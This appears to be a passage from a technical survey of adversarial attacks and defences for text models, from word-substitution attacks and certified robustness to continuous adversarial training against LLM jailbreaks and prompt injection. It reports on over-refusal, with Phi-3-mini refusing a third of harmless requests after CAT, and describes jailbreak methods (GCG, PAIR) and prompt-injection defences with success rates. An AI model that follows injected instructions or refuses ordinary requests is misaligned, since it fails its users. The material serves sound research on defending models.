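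GBDA can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them. It also needs a table, Θ, with about 1.5 million entries for a 50-token input and a vocabulary of 30,522, even though most attacks change only a few words.

### Retrievers, rerankers and reward models

Current attacks on models that score text still use HotFlip's idea, combined with many forward passes. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked retrievers, which compare a vector for a search query with vectors for passages; rerankers, which process the query and a passage together; and reward models, which rate a chatbot's responses. The attack succeeds if an irrelevant passage rises to first place, or if a response that people rejected outscores the one they preferred.

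At each step, the search uses the gradient to make 16 altered versions of each of 16 texts. The model scores all 256, and the best 16 go on to the next step. After 512 steps, the model has scored up to 131,072 candidates. For comparison, the same search also used simple random edits, such as swapping letters or deleting words, and replacements from a language model. The table gives success rates on models without adversarial training, with the average number of steps in brackets. Failed attacks count as 512 steps.

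| Source of candidates | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 100% (16) | 97.9% (62) | 95.3% (94) |
| Random edits | 99.7% (63) | 94.2% (122) | 93.3% (98) |
| Language model | 100% (34) | 93.8% (88) | 99.3% (49) |

Compared with random edits, using the gradient reduced the number of steps by about three quarters on the retriever but made almost no difference on the reward model. On the reward model, the language model's proposals worked faster, and they don't require access to the weights. With this many forward passes, even poor proposals usually succeed eventually.

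The gradient-guided swaps also tend to produce nonsense. In one example, a passage about trees ranked first for a query about caffeine after 40 swaps, but by then contained phrases such as "elusive roots handcuffs the beat". Nonsense like this would disqualify an attack on a film review, because the altered review has to keep its meaning. It matters less for search, because a garbled passage about trees is still a bad answer to a question about caffeine.

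Tamber and colleagues then trained reward models on gradient-guided swaps. This reduced the success rate of the gradient attack from 95.3% to 68.3%, but swaps proposed by the language model still succeeded 97.0% of the time. They also warn that a small search budget can make a defence look better than it is. When they limited a random-edit attack to 8 texts, 8 variants of each and 128 steps, adversarial training appeared to improve a retriever's robustness much more than it did under the full search.

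## Synonym sets as convex regions

For text, a list of allowed synonyms is a more precise perturbation set than a radius around a word vector. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let an attacker replace every word xᵢ with any word from a finite list Syn(xᵢ), which includes xᵢ itself. The perturbation set is then

S(x) = {x′ : x′ᵢ ∈ Syn(xᵢ) for every i}

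A ten-word sentence with four choices per word has about a million versions, and the median film review in the IMDB collection has 10³¹. Nobody can test them all, so researchers enclose the vectors of each word's synonyms in a convex region and work with that region instead of the individual versions.

Jia and colleagues adapted their synonym lists from an earlier attack by Moustafa Alzantot and colleagues. A word's synonyms are up to eight of its nearest neighbours in a set of "counter-fitted" vectors, which are adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. At test time, a language model also filters out replacements that make the text much less probable. The classifiers use different vectors, in which the same synonyms may be far apart.

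Giving all synonyms the same vector would prevent swaps between them from changing the output, but it would also merge words with opposite meanings, because chains of synonyms can connect them. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary would share one vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Ball, box and hull

Suppose a word at (0, 0) has two synonyms, at (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1). An ℓ2 ball centred on the original word needs a radius of 1.02 to contain both. The smallest axis-aligned box takes the lowest and highest value of each coordinate,

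lⱼ = min v(w)ⱼ and uⱼ = max v(w)ⱼ, over all w in the list

which gives a square with corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The convex hull, the smallest convex set containing the three points, is a triangle. The table shows the linear maximiser of each region for a loss gradient of (1, −0.5).

| Region | Area | Linear maximiser | First-order gain | Is it a word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull | 0.48 | (1, 0.2) | 0.90 | yes |
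| Box | 1.00 | (1, 0) | 1.00 | no |
| Ball | 3.27 | (0.91, −0.46) | 1.14 | no |

All three regions contain every synonym, but the box and the ball overstate what an attacker can gain by choosing a synonym. In practice, though, training methods usually use a ball of the same radius for every word, so a small radius leaves out many synonyms and a large one takes in unrelated words.

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, compared the sizes of the three regions for real synonym lists. On average, the hull had 29.2% of the area of the smallest box and 8.4% of the area of the smallest ball. But they first projected the word vectors onto two dimensions, so these ratios don't describe the regions a classifier works in. The hull of a word and eight synonyms has at most eight dimensions, so it has no volume in a 300-dimensional space. A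 ball does have volume there, as does a box with some width in every coordinate.

### The best single step ends at a word

A sign step can leave the hull. In the example, FGSM with ε = 0.5 moves to (0.5, −0.5), which is outside both the triangle and the square. But all the hull's extreme points are words, so by the extreme-point rule, at least one word maximises any linear function over the hull.

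For a whole text, write vᵢ for the original vector at position i and vᵢⱼ for the vector of the j-th word on its list. A point in the hull is a weighted average Σⱼ wᵢⱼvᵢⱼ, with weights that are at least 0 and sum to 1. If gᵢ is the gradient at position i, the first-order change in the loss is

Σᵢ gᵢ · (Σⱼ wᵢⱼvᵢⱼ − vᵢ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sᵢⱼ, where sᵢⱼ = gᵢ · (vᵢⱼ − vᵢ)

The swap score sᵢⱼ is the estimate HotFlip uses to rank replacements. At each position, the inner sum is a weighted average of swap scores, so it is largest when the best-scoring word has all the weight. If two words tie for the best score, a mixture of them does equally well, but the attacker can still choose either word alone.

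A single gradient step therefore gives a real text with the best-scoring synonym at every position, so no rounding is needed. The original word has a score of 0, so the predicted gain is never negative, although the actual loss may decrease.

An attack that takes several smaller steps may stop at a point between words that corresponds to no word. With the curved loss from the earlier swap example, v₁ − 0.5v₂ − 1.5v₁², both synonyms lower the loss, but it rises by 0.135 at (0.3, 0.06), the worst point in the triangle. Training a model to resist this point defends it against an input that nobody can write.

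### Interval bound propagation

The box includes more impossible inputs than the hull, but it makes guarantees easy to compute. Interval bound propagation passes a lower and an upper limit for every number through the network, layer by layer. For a unit that computes a·v + b from inputs between l and u, the limits are

a·(l + u)/2 + b ± |a|·(u − l)/2

where |a| contains the absolute values of the weights. The last term is the largest change that a linear function can undergo from the centre of the box, the same quantity that FGSM achieves on a cube. An activation function that never decreases, such as a ReLU, maps the two limits to the limits of its output.

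For example, suppose a small network reads the word vector from the example and computes

h₁ = max(0, v₁ − v₂), h₂ = max(0, v₁ + v₂), s = 1.9 − h₁ − 0.5h₂

and is correct if s is positive. The scores of the three words are 1.9, 0.5 and 1.3, so it classifies all of them correctly. In the box, v₁ and v₂ both lie between 0 and 1. This puts h₁ between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 2, so s is at least 1.9 − 1 − 1 = −0.1. The method can't certify the word, although no synonym causes an error.

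The bound is too low mainly because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. h₁ equals 1 only at (1, 0) and h₂ equals 2 only at (1, 1), so no point gives both values. The actual lowest score in the box is 0.4. If the constant in s were 2.5 instead of 1.9, the computed bound would be 0.5, which would prove that every synonym is safe.

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) starts from the hull and uses boxes only from the first layer onwards. It runs each corner of the hull through the first layer and records the lowest and highest output of every unit. These bounds are valid because a linear function on the hull reaches its minimum and maximum at corners, and the activation preserves the order of values. In the example, the three words give h₁ values of 0, 0.8 and 0 and h₂ values of 0, 1.2 and 1.2.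 The bound on s becomes 1.9 − 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.5, so the network passes.

### Training for a certificate

Interval bounds are usually too loose for a network trained normally. Jia and colleagues therefore minimise a weighted sum of the normal loss and its upper bound over the box, gradually enlarging the boxes during training. The network also learns to transform the word vectors before the boxes are computed, so that synonyms fit into tighter boxes. Without this transformation, a convolutional classifier reached at most 52.2% certified accuracy on held-out IMDB reviews.

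With robust training, the convolutional classifier was provably correct on every allowed version of 74.2% of test reviews. Its accuracy was 75.0% under Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack, which repeatedly alters and recombines a population of candidate texts. The true robust accuracy for these lists therefore lies between 74.2% and 75.0%. Without robust training, the same classifier had 7.9% accuracy under the attack, and training on random substitutions raised this only to 35.2%. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while attacking them took more than three hours. Robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

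Huang and colleagues show that a certificate can reveal what an attack misses. They trained classifiers of film-review sentences to withstand typing errors that replace up to three characters with ones from neighbouring keys. The sentences are short enough to test every combination of these errors, and the largest search covers 1,436,026 combinations.

| Training method | Unaltered sentences | HotFlip attack | Every combination |
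|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial, with HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Adversarial training looked slightly better than interval training under HotFlip, but exhaustive search found errors on most sentences. Synonym swaps allow far fewer combinations, and with them the two methods were much closer under exhaustive search, at 74.6% and 76.5%.

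Depth seriously limits interval bounds. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable interval result for BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers. In the small network above, a single layer produced the slack of 0.5, and each further layer starts from intervals that are already too wide.

### Free weights and a penalty on mixing

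Hull-based training gives up the certificate and searches for bad points inside the hull. A gradient step on the weights wᵢⱼ could make some of them negative or change their sum, and the attack would then have to project them back. Dong and colleagues avoid this by computing the weights from unrestricted numbers zᵢⱼ with a softmax:

wᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢₖ)

Whatever values zᵢⱼ takes, the weights are positive and sum to 1, so the point stays in the hull. The attack GBDA uses similar weights over the whole vocabulary, while here they cover only the words on the synonym list. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to zᵢⱼ is

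wᵢⱼ (sᵢⱼ − s̄ᵢ)

where s̄ᵢ is the weighted average of the swap scores at position i, with gradients taken at the current point. A gradient step therefore raises zᵢⱼ for words with above-average scores and lowers it for the rest. The change is small for words that already have little weight.

Nothing so far favours real words over mixtures. Dong and colleagues subtract a penalty from the attack's objective, proportional to the average entropy of the weights,

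H(wᵢ) = −Σⱼ wᵢⱼ log wᵢⱼ

The entropy is 0 when one word has all the weight, about 0.39 for weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and 0.69 for an even split between two words. The penalty pulls the attack towards the corners of the hull without forcing it to reach one. The attack runs for ten iterations on each batch, and training then lowers the classifier's loss on the resulting vectors.

Training updates the word vectors along with the classifier's weights. Every word in the mixture contributes to the perturbed vector, so each update adjusts all the synonyms' vectors together. Dong and colleagues kept the resulting vectors fixed and used them to train a new recurrent classifier (an LSTM) without any defence. Its accuracy under the genetic attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% with standard vectors, so the vectors themselves provide much of the robustness.

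*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier hull method. During training, it draws random starting weights and then improves them with gradient steps. At test time, it averages predictions over 16 random points in the hulls of the words it receives. An attacker may already have replaced one of those words with a synonym whose own synonyms lie outside the original word's hull, so the training hull also includes synonyms of synonyms. Leaving these out lowered accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack by 45 percentage points from 75.4%. Leaving out the gradient steps lowered it by 34.6 points.

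### The defences compared

Dong and colleagues tested the three regions with the same synonym lists. They also trained models on first-order word swaps in the style of HotFlip. PWWS is a greedy attack that replaces the most influential words first. Unlike the genetic attack here, it did not have to satisfy the language model. The first table gives accuracy on IMDB:

| Training method | LSTM: no attack | LSTM: genetic | LSTM: PWWS | Convolutional: no attack | Convolutional: genetic | Convolutional: PWWS |
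|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 87.2% | 7.0% | 11.3% |
| First-order swaps | 83.2% | 72.5% | 66.7% | 80.3% | 51.2% | 74.1% |
| ℓ2 ball | 84.6% | 20.1% | 11.7% | 84.5% | 36.7% | 46.2% |
| Box | 76.8% | 64.7% | 59.6% | 81.0% | 75.0% | 69.5% |
| Hull | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% | 81.7% | 78.2% | 76.2% |

The second gives results on SNLI, where a model must predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One model sums the word vectors of each sentence, and the other uses attention to compare words across the two sentences.

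| Training method | Summed vectors: no attack | Summed vectors: genetic | Summed vectors: PWWS | Attention: no attack | Attention: genetic | Attention: PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.1% | 28.8% | 15.4% | 82.6% | 30.2% | 9.0% |
| First-order swaps | 78.2% | 65.6% | 57.2% | 77.6% | 66.7% | 58.6% |
| ℓ2 ball | 74.8% | 35.0% | 16.7% | 73.5% | 33.1% | 15.4% |
| Box | 79.4% | 75.0% | 72.1% | 77.1% | 73.7% | 67.9% |
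| Hull | 77.2% | 76.3% | 75.1% | 76.3% | 74.5% | 72.8% |

The ball was clearly the worst of the three regions. The hull beat the box under every attack, but the margin under the genetic attack ranged from 14.3 percentage points for the LSTM to 0.8 for the attention model. On SNLI, training with the hull gave lower accuracy on unaltered text than training with the box.

These tables don't isolate the effect of the region's shape. The box results come from training on a guaranteed upper bound, while the hull results come from training on attacks, with an entropy penalty and word vectors that adapt to them. Dong and colleagues' test of the penalty shows how much this matters. The table shows the accuracy of hull-trained models for different penalty strengths:

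| Penalty strength | IMDB, convolutional: genetic | IMDB, convolutional: PWWS | SNLI, summed vectors: genetic | SNLI, summed vectors: PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.1% | 61.6% | 73.4% | 73.7% |
| 5 | 76.8% | 71.7% | 75.1% | 74.0% |
| 10 | 78.2% | 75.7% | 76.3% | 75.1% |
| 15 | 76.1% | 78.3% | 73.7% | 73.3% |

Without the penalty, the hull barely beat the box on IMDB under the genetic attack (75.1% to 75.0%) and did worse under PWWS (61.6% to 69.5%). Beating the box there therefore required keeping the attack close to real words as well as using a smaller region. At a penalty strength of 15, accuracy fell in three of the four columns, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the penalty preventing the attack from finding strong perturbations.

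Hull training also works on BERT, for which interval bounds are too loose. Dong and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 92.2% to 77.5%. When Zhou and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI, accuracy on unaltered text fell much less, from 90.5% to 89.3%, but accuracy under the genetic attack without a language-model filter was only 61.6%.

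A model that is correct throughout the hulls is correct for every listed substitution, but hull training doesn't guarantee this because it tests only the points that its attack finds. The hull-trained LSTM's 79.0% is therefore an upper bound on its robust accuracy. The box-trained LSTM did worse under attack, at 64.7%, but Jia and colleagues certified 63.0%. In Huang and colleagues' work on typing errors, accuracy fell from 74.9% to 25.8% under exhaustive search, so robust accuracy after hull training may be well below the accuracy measured under attack.

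### A cap on the number of changes

In their tests, Jia, Zhou, Dong and their respective colleagues let the attacker replace every word that has a synonym. Limiting the number of replaced words would be more realistic for attacks that must go unnoticed, but it would make the perturbation set non-convex, even if each word could move freely within its convex hull. A limit on the number of changed pixels has the same effect for images.

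A single first-order step remains easy, because the attacker can find the best swap at each position and keep only the highest-scoring ones. Certification is harder. For a cap of k changes, Huang and colleagues take the hull of the original text and all versions with one substitution, then enlarge it k times around the original. To see that this covers every permitted text, write x for the original vectors and dₘ for the change made by one substitution. A text with k substitutions is

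x + d₁ + … + dₖ = (1/k) Σₘ (x + k dₘ)

This is an average of k corners of the enlarged hull, so it lies inside the hull. But at each of these corners, one word moves k times the distance to its synonym. With k = 3, the first synonym in the earlier example would move from (1, 0.2) to (3, 0.6), where there may be no related word.

### Wrong synonyms and changes outside the list

A guarantee is only as good as the synonym list it relies on. In the examples Jia and colleagues give, the genetic attack changes "bad cliched writing" to "wicked cliched writing", "incredible" to "unthinkable", and "how the did it" (a typo in the original review) to "how the am it". A reader can often still tell whether the reviewer liked the film, but these are poor synonyms. Training a classifier to ignore such differences may also teach it to ignore differences that matter, as with the MNIST model that kept its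 original answer after the digit had changed.

The list also leaves out other edits. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) note in *CERT-ED* that a certificate covering only substitutions no longer holds if a single word is inserted. Their method certifies any combination of insertions, deletions and replacements up to a fixed number. It classifies many copies of a text with words deleted at random and takes the most common answer. On IMDB, with each word deleted with 90% probability, the median certificate covered two edits at 95% confidence. Two edits are few in a 231-word review, but they can involve any word, whereas the synonym certificates cover changes throughout the text but only to listed words.

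Recent certification work still uses the same definition of synonyms. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) both take each word's nearest neighbours within a fixed distance in embedding space and aim to prove that no combination of these substitutions changes the prediction. The certificate therefore depends on how well the embedding separates synonyms from antonyms, which is a problem if "better" is the nearest neighbour of "worst".

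Attacks have moved beyond such lists. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents a genetic attack that chooses replacements to fit the surrounding words, without requiring them to be synonyms or even the same part of speech. In the best case, it reduced a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE, which proposes replacements with a language model, reduced it to 27.6%. However, it changed almost twice as many words as BAE, and its texts were slightly less similar in meaning to the originals. The targets were well-known pretrained models, so the result doesn't show how a hull-trained classifier would do. But many of the replacements could lie outside the hull, where neither training on synonyms nor a synonym certificate offers any assurance.

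## Training language models on perturbed word vectors

A developer can train a model on vectors that don't correspond to any word, although an attacker who can submit only text can't use them. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) was the first paper to improve a text model by training on such vectors.

Their classifier was an LSTM. They join the embeddings of a text's words into one long vector s, compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to s, and add

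r = ε g / ‖g‖₂

The perturbation r is the step within an ℓ2 ball that increases the loss most, to first order. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus the loss at s + r, where s is the text's concatenated word vectors. Because the ball limits the total change across the whole text, the vectors of words with the largest gradients move furthest.

### A fixed scale for the embeddings

A pixel's brightness range is fixed, but a model learns its own embeddings and can change their scale. Suppose training doubles every embedding and halves the weights that read them. The model's output stays the same for every text, but a perturbation of radius ε now has half the effect. Training could continue this rescaling until the perturbation hardly mattered, without making the classifier any more stable.

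Miyato and colleagues prevent this by standardising the embeddings. They subtract each coordinate's average over the vocabulary and divide by its standard deviation, weighting each word by its frequency in the training texts. A vector of 256 numbers then has a typical length of √256 = 16, and the joined vector of an average IMDB review, with 239 words, has a length of about 247. They found that ε = 5, about 2% of that length, worked very well.

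### Fewer errors on ordinary reviews

They also tried virtual adversarial training, which looks for the small step that most changes the model's output probabilities and penalises that change. The method needs no labels, so they could add 50,000 unlabelled reviews to the 25,000 labelled ones. The table shows error rates on unaltered IMDB test reviews.

| Training method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.39% |
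| Random noise, labelled reviews | 7.20% |
| Random noise, all reviews | 6.78% |
| Adversarial | 6.21% |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91% |
| Adversarial and virtual adversarial | 6.09% |

Adversarial training classified about 295 more of the 25,000 test reviews correctly than ordinary training did. Random noise helped less because it barely raises the loss. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) reports similar results from a separate implementation, with error rates of 6.12% for adversarial training and 5.69% for virtual adversarial training.

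The gains were less consistent on Rotten Tomatoes, which has fewer and shorter labelled texts. Adversarial training reduced the error rate from 17.9% to 16.8%, but virtual adversarial training raised it to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the penalty on unlabelled text outweighed the loss on the labelled sentences.

Adversarial training also changed the embeddings. "Bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good" in the ordinary model, but the nineteenth after adversarial training. If a small step from "good" can reach the region around "bad", the perturbed review has a high loss, and training reduces that loss by moving the two words apart.

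These results all come from tests on unaltered text. Miyato and colleagues describe their method as "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary". The later synonym tests by Dong and colleagues support this caution, since training in an ℓ2 ball protected their LSTM far less than training in the convex hull.

### Continuous adversarial training

Interest in the method as a defence revived with large language models. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. Training on jailbreaks is expensive if the algorithm has to search for new token sequences at every step. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturb the embeddings of harmful requests instead. For a request with embeddings e₁, …, eₙ, their perturbation set is

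{(e₁ + δ₁, …, eₙ + δₙ) : ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every i}

Here each token has its own ball, whereas Miyato and colleagues used one ball for the whole text. The radius is a percentage of the average size of the model's token embeddings, and was 5% to 7.5% for the models with seven billion weights. Perturbations this small may well round back to the original text, as those of Liu and colleagues did.

The inner attack aims for a particular harmful reply ŷ. It takes ten steps of the form

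δ ← δ + α sign(∇ log p(ŷ | x + δ))

within the balls. The sign comes from FGSM, although the balls here are ℓ2 balls. The model's weights are then adjusted to lower

−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y′ | x′)

where y is a refusal and (x′, y′) is an ordinary request with a good answer. Lowering this loss makes the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely on the perturbed request, while the last term keeps the model useful. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had found such a term necessary, because otherwise a model can do well by refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues call this method CAT and use seven ordinary examples for every harmful one. A variant, CAPO, needs no ordinary examples because its loss keeps the model close to its original output probabilities.

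Mazeika and colleagues' own method, R2D2, trains on token sequences. It takes 2,570 forward and backward passes to produce one adversarial example, 128.5 times the 20 that CAT and CAPO take. Over all of training, R2D2 used 165.6 million passes, CAPO about 553,000 and CAT 234,000. R2D2 used 299 times as many passes as CAPO and about 700 times as many as CAT, partly because it trained on more examples.

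### Measured protection against jailbreaks

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. The table gives the success rates of GCG, an attack that searches for token sequences, and PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request. The last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
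|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Original | 87.5% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Gemma-2B | Original | 70.0% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Gemma-2B | CAT | 5.0% | 15.0% | 100% |
| Gemma-2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 25.0% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5.0% | 40.0% | 65.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.0% |

Training on vectors that match no text made attacks built from real tokens clearly less successful. It worked much less reliably against rewritten requests, and CAT did not change PAIR's success rate on Phi-3-mini. After CAT, Phi-3-mini also began to refuse about a third of the harmless requests. These were commands such as "Tell me a story", phrased like the harmful requests in the training data, so the model had partly learned to refuse a style of sentence.

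The protection came from the perturbations. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with the CAPO loss but without perturbations, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points. It fell by 62.5 points with a single step of size ε, the closest equivalent to FGSM training, and by 52.5 points with ten steps. The single-step model lost slightly more on tests of general knowledge than the ten-step model. Xhonneux and colleagues don't report a multi-step embedding attack on the single-step model, so it may still have catastrophically overfit.

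They also compared the losses of several Gemma models under embedding attacks and under GCG, and found a correlation of 0.99. They suggest that embedding attacks could therefore replace slow token searches when testing robustness. But their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they calculated the correlation from only four models.

### Real rewritings as starting points

*MixAT* (2025) addresses the weakness against rewritten requests. A rewritten request can keep its meaning while sharing few words with the original, so its embeddings may lie far outside the small balls that CAT searches. The method therefore first rewrites the request and then perturbs the embeddings of the new version. If R(x) is the set of rewritings, its perturbation set is

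{x′ + δ : x′ ∈ R(x) and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε}

which is a collection of balls centred on real texts. During training, some batches still use the unaltered request as the centre. An alternative, DualAT, trains on either a rewriting or a perturbed original, but never perturbs a rewriting.

The table shows attack success on Zephyr-7B. In the last column, a request counts as a failure if any of seven tests succeeds, including making the request unaltered.

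| Training | GCG | PAIR | Any of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Perturbed embeddings (CAT) | 12.5% | 55.0% | 67.5% |
| Rewritings | 55.0% | 15.0% | 77.5% |
| Either (DualAT) | 10.0% | 15.0% | 22.5% |
| Both together (MixAT) | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% |

Training on perturbed embeddings protected mainly against token searches, and training on rewritings protected mainly against rewriting attacks, so a model trained on only one of them still failed on most requests. Combining the two produced most of the improvement. The further gain from perturbing the rewritings is less certain. All the success rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40 test requests and a difference of only three requests between DualAT and MixAT.

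Adding token sequences from GCG to the training data reduced the last figure to 7.5%, but made training eight times as expensive. Whether MixAT or CAT preserved more usefulness depended on the model. On a test of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, MixAT scored higher than CAT on Zephyr-7B (74.0% vs. 50.0%) but lower on Llama3-8B (40.0% vs. 48.4%). The original models both scored about 98% or higher.

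### A theory of why it works

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, try to prove that perturbing embeddings protects against changes to the input itself. They study a much simpler task than answering requests, in which the model sees N input vectors with their correct outputs under a linear function and must predict the output for one more input. A matrix W first turns each input into an embedding, and a simplified transformer with linear attention then makes the prediction.

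In training, an attacker may move each example's embedding by up to ε. At test time, the attacker instead changes the last M inputs, before W is applied, by up to ρ each. Fu and Wang prove that the expected error under this second attack is at most a constant plus a term proportional to

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

The σᵢ are the singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. If the singular values stay the same, a larger training radius ε lowers the bound. Fu and Wang conclude that this explains why continuous adversarial training works.

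The proof requires several assumptions:

- The inputs and the linear functions follow normal distributions.
- Embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs.
- The attention weights start from a special symmetric form.
- Training minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss, because the loss itself is too hard to analyse.

The condition that the singular values stay the same also matters because training adjusts W. If W has two singular values, both equal to 1, raising ε from 0 to 2 lowers the fraction in the bound from 2 to 2/17, or about 0.12. If both are 10, the same change lowers it only to 1.997. Miyato and colleagues avoided this problem by standardising. A falling upper bound also doesn't prove that the error falls.

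The theorem deals with vectors of numbers rather than tokens. Fu and Wang justify the comparison with language models by noting that a language model also computes embeddings with a matrix, applied to one-hot vectors. They also rely on earlier work by Fu and colleagues (2025) on attacks that append text to a prompt. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), that work found that training on added sequences of one length protects against quadratically longer ones.

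### Experiments on six models

The bound suggests that singular values should be neither very large nor very small. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty on their variance to CAT and call the result ER-CAT. They trained six models with ε = 0.05 and attacked each with 100 harmful requests, five times per request. They measured usefulness by win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of an older model, after correcting for length.

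| Model | GCG: original | GCG: CAT | GCG: ER-CAT | Win rate: original | Win rate: CAT | Win rate: ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
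| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

CAT reduced the attack success rate in 35 of the 36 tested combinations of model and attack, which is good evidence that the protection extends beyond GCG. But the average win rate fell from 83% to 47%, so some of the models became much less useful.

The evidence for the theory is weaker. ER-CAT gave Vicuna-7B a much higher win rate than CAT did, but it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's win rate by 16 points and added little protection. Changing the strength of the new penalty fivefold had no consistent effect, which Fu and Wang attribute to the optimiser. They also kept the radius ε fixed, so these experiments don't test the main prediction that a larger radius gives more protection. Xhonneux and colleagues varied the radius. They report in their main text that larger values made Gemma more robust and less useful, but they describe the opposite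 trend in their appendix.

### A negative result for prompt injection

In early 2026, *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) described continuous training as a considerable improvement in robustness with far less computation. In October, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) reported in *SecPO* that it had not helped them defend against prompt injection, in which a web page or email that an assistant reads for its user contains an instruction from someone else. The assistant should ignore that instruction and finish the user's task.

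They started from a defence that trains on injections written from fixed templates. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one reply to another while staying close to the original model. For the continuous version, they added ten adjustable vectors to each injection and optimised them for five or ten steps to make the model follow the injection. They tried three positions for the vectors with each step count, giving six configurations on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

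The table gives attack success on SEP, a benchmark of 9,160 tasks, and scores on two tests of general ability. The last row comes from a separate experiment that used DPO to train on the strongest of 240 candidate texts for each example.

| Training | Steps | Attack success | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | GSM8K (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.1% | 46.5% | 82.9% |
| Fixed text | – | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% |
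| Vectors at random positions | 5 | 7.0% | 45.3% | 82.6% |
| Vectors at random positions | 10 | 4.4% | 40.4% | 79.8% |
| Vectors between sentences | 5 | 3.3% | 45.2% | 83.0% |
| Vectors between sentences | 10 | 2.2% | 25.9% | 69.7% |
| Vectors at the end | 5 | 4.4% | 46.7% | 83.5% |
| Vectors at the end | 10 | 2.2% | 38.9% | 80.4% |
| Text found by search | – | 2.3% | 46.2% | 82.6% |

No continuous configuration beat training on fixed text. More steps improved security but also damaged general ability, most severely when the vectors were between sentences. Chen and colleagues therefore used text for the rest of their work. They added that real attackers supply text and can't choose embeddings.

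The attack success rates are weak evidence against continuous training because the test uses fixed templates similar to those in the fixed-text training, which leaves little room for improvement. Training on searched text did no better on this test, at 2.3%. But three attacks that adapt to the model succeeded 84.6% to 95.1% of the time after fixed-text training and only 23.5% to 31.9% of the time after training on searched text. Chen and colleagues don't report adaptive attacks on the continuous models, so those models could be better or worse than the fixed-text model against these attacks, which matter most. The loss of general ability is a clearer drawback of continuous training, because training on searched text largely avoided it.

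### Why the results differ

The difference between the threats probably matters more than the choice of model, since CAT reduced jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B in Fu and Wang's tests. A model should refuse a harmful request however the user words it, so it can learn to recognise the subject. An injected instruction may be harmless in itself, and the model would be right to follow the same words if they came from the user. The model therefore has to learn to recognise where an instruction came from, and perturbing a few vectors may teach it little about that.

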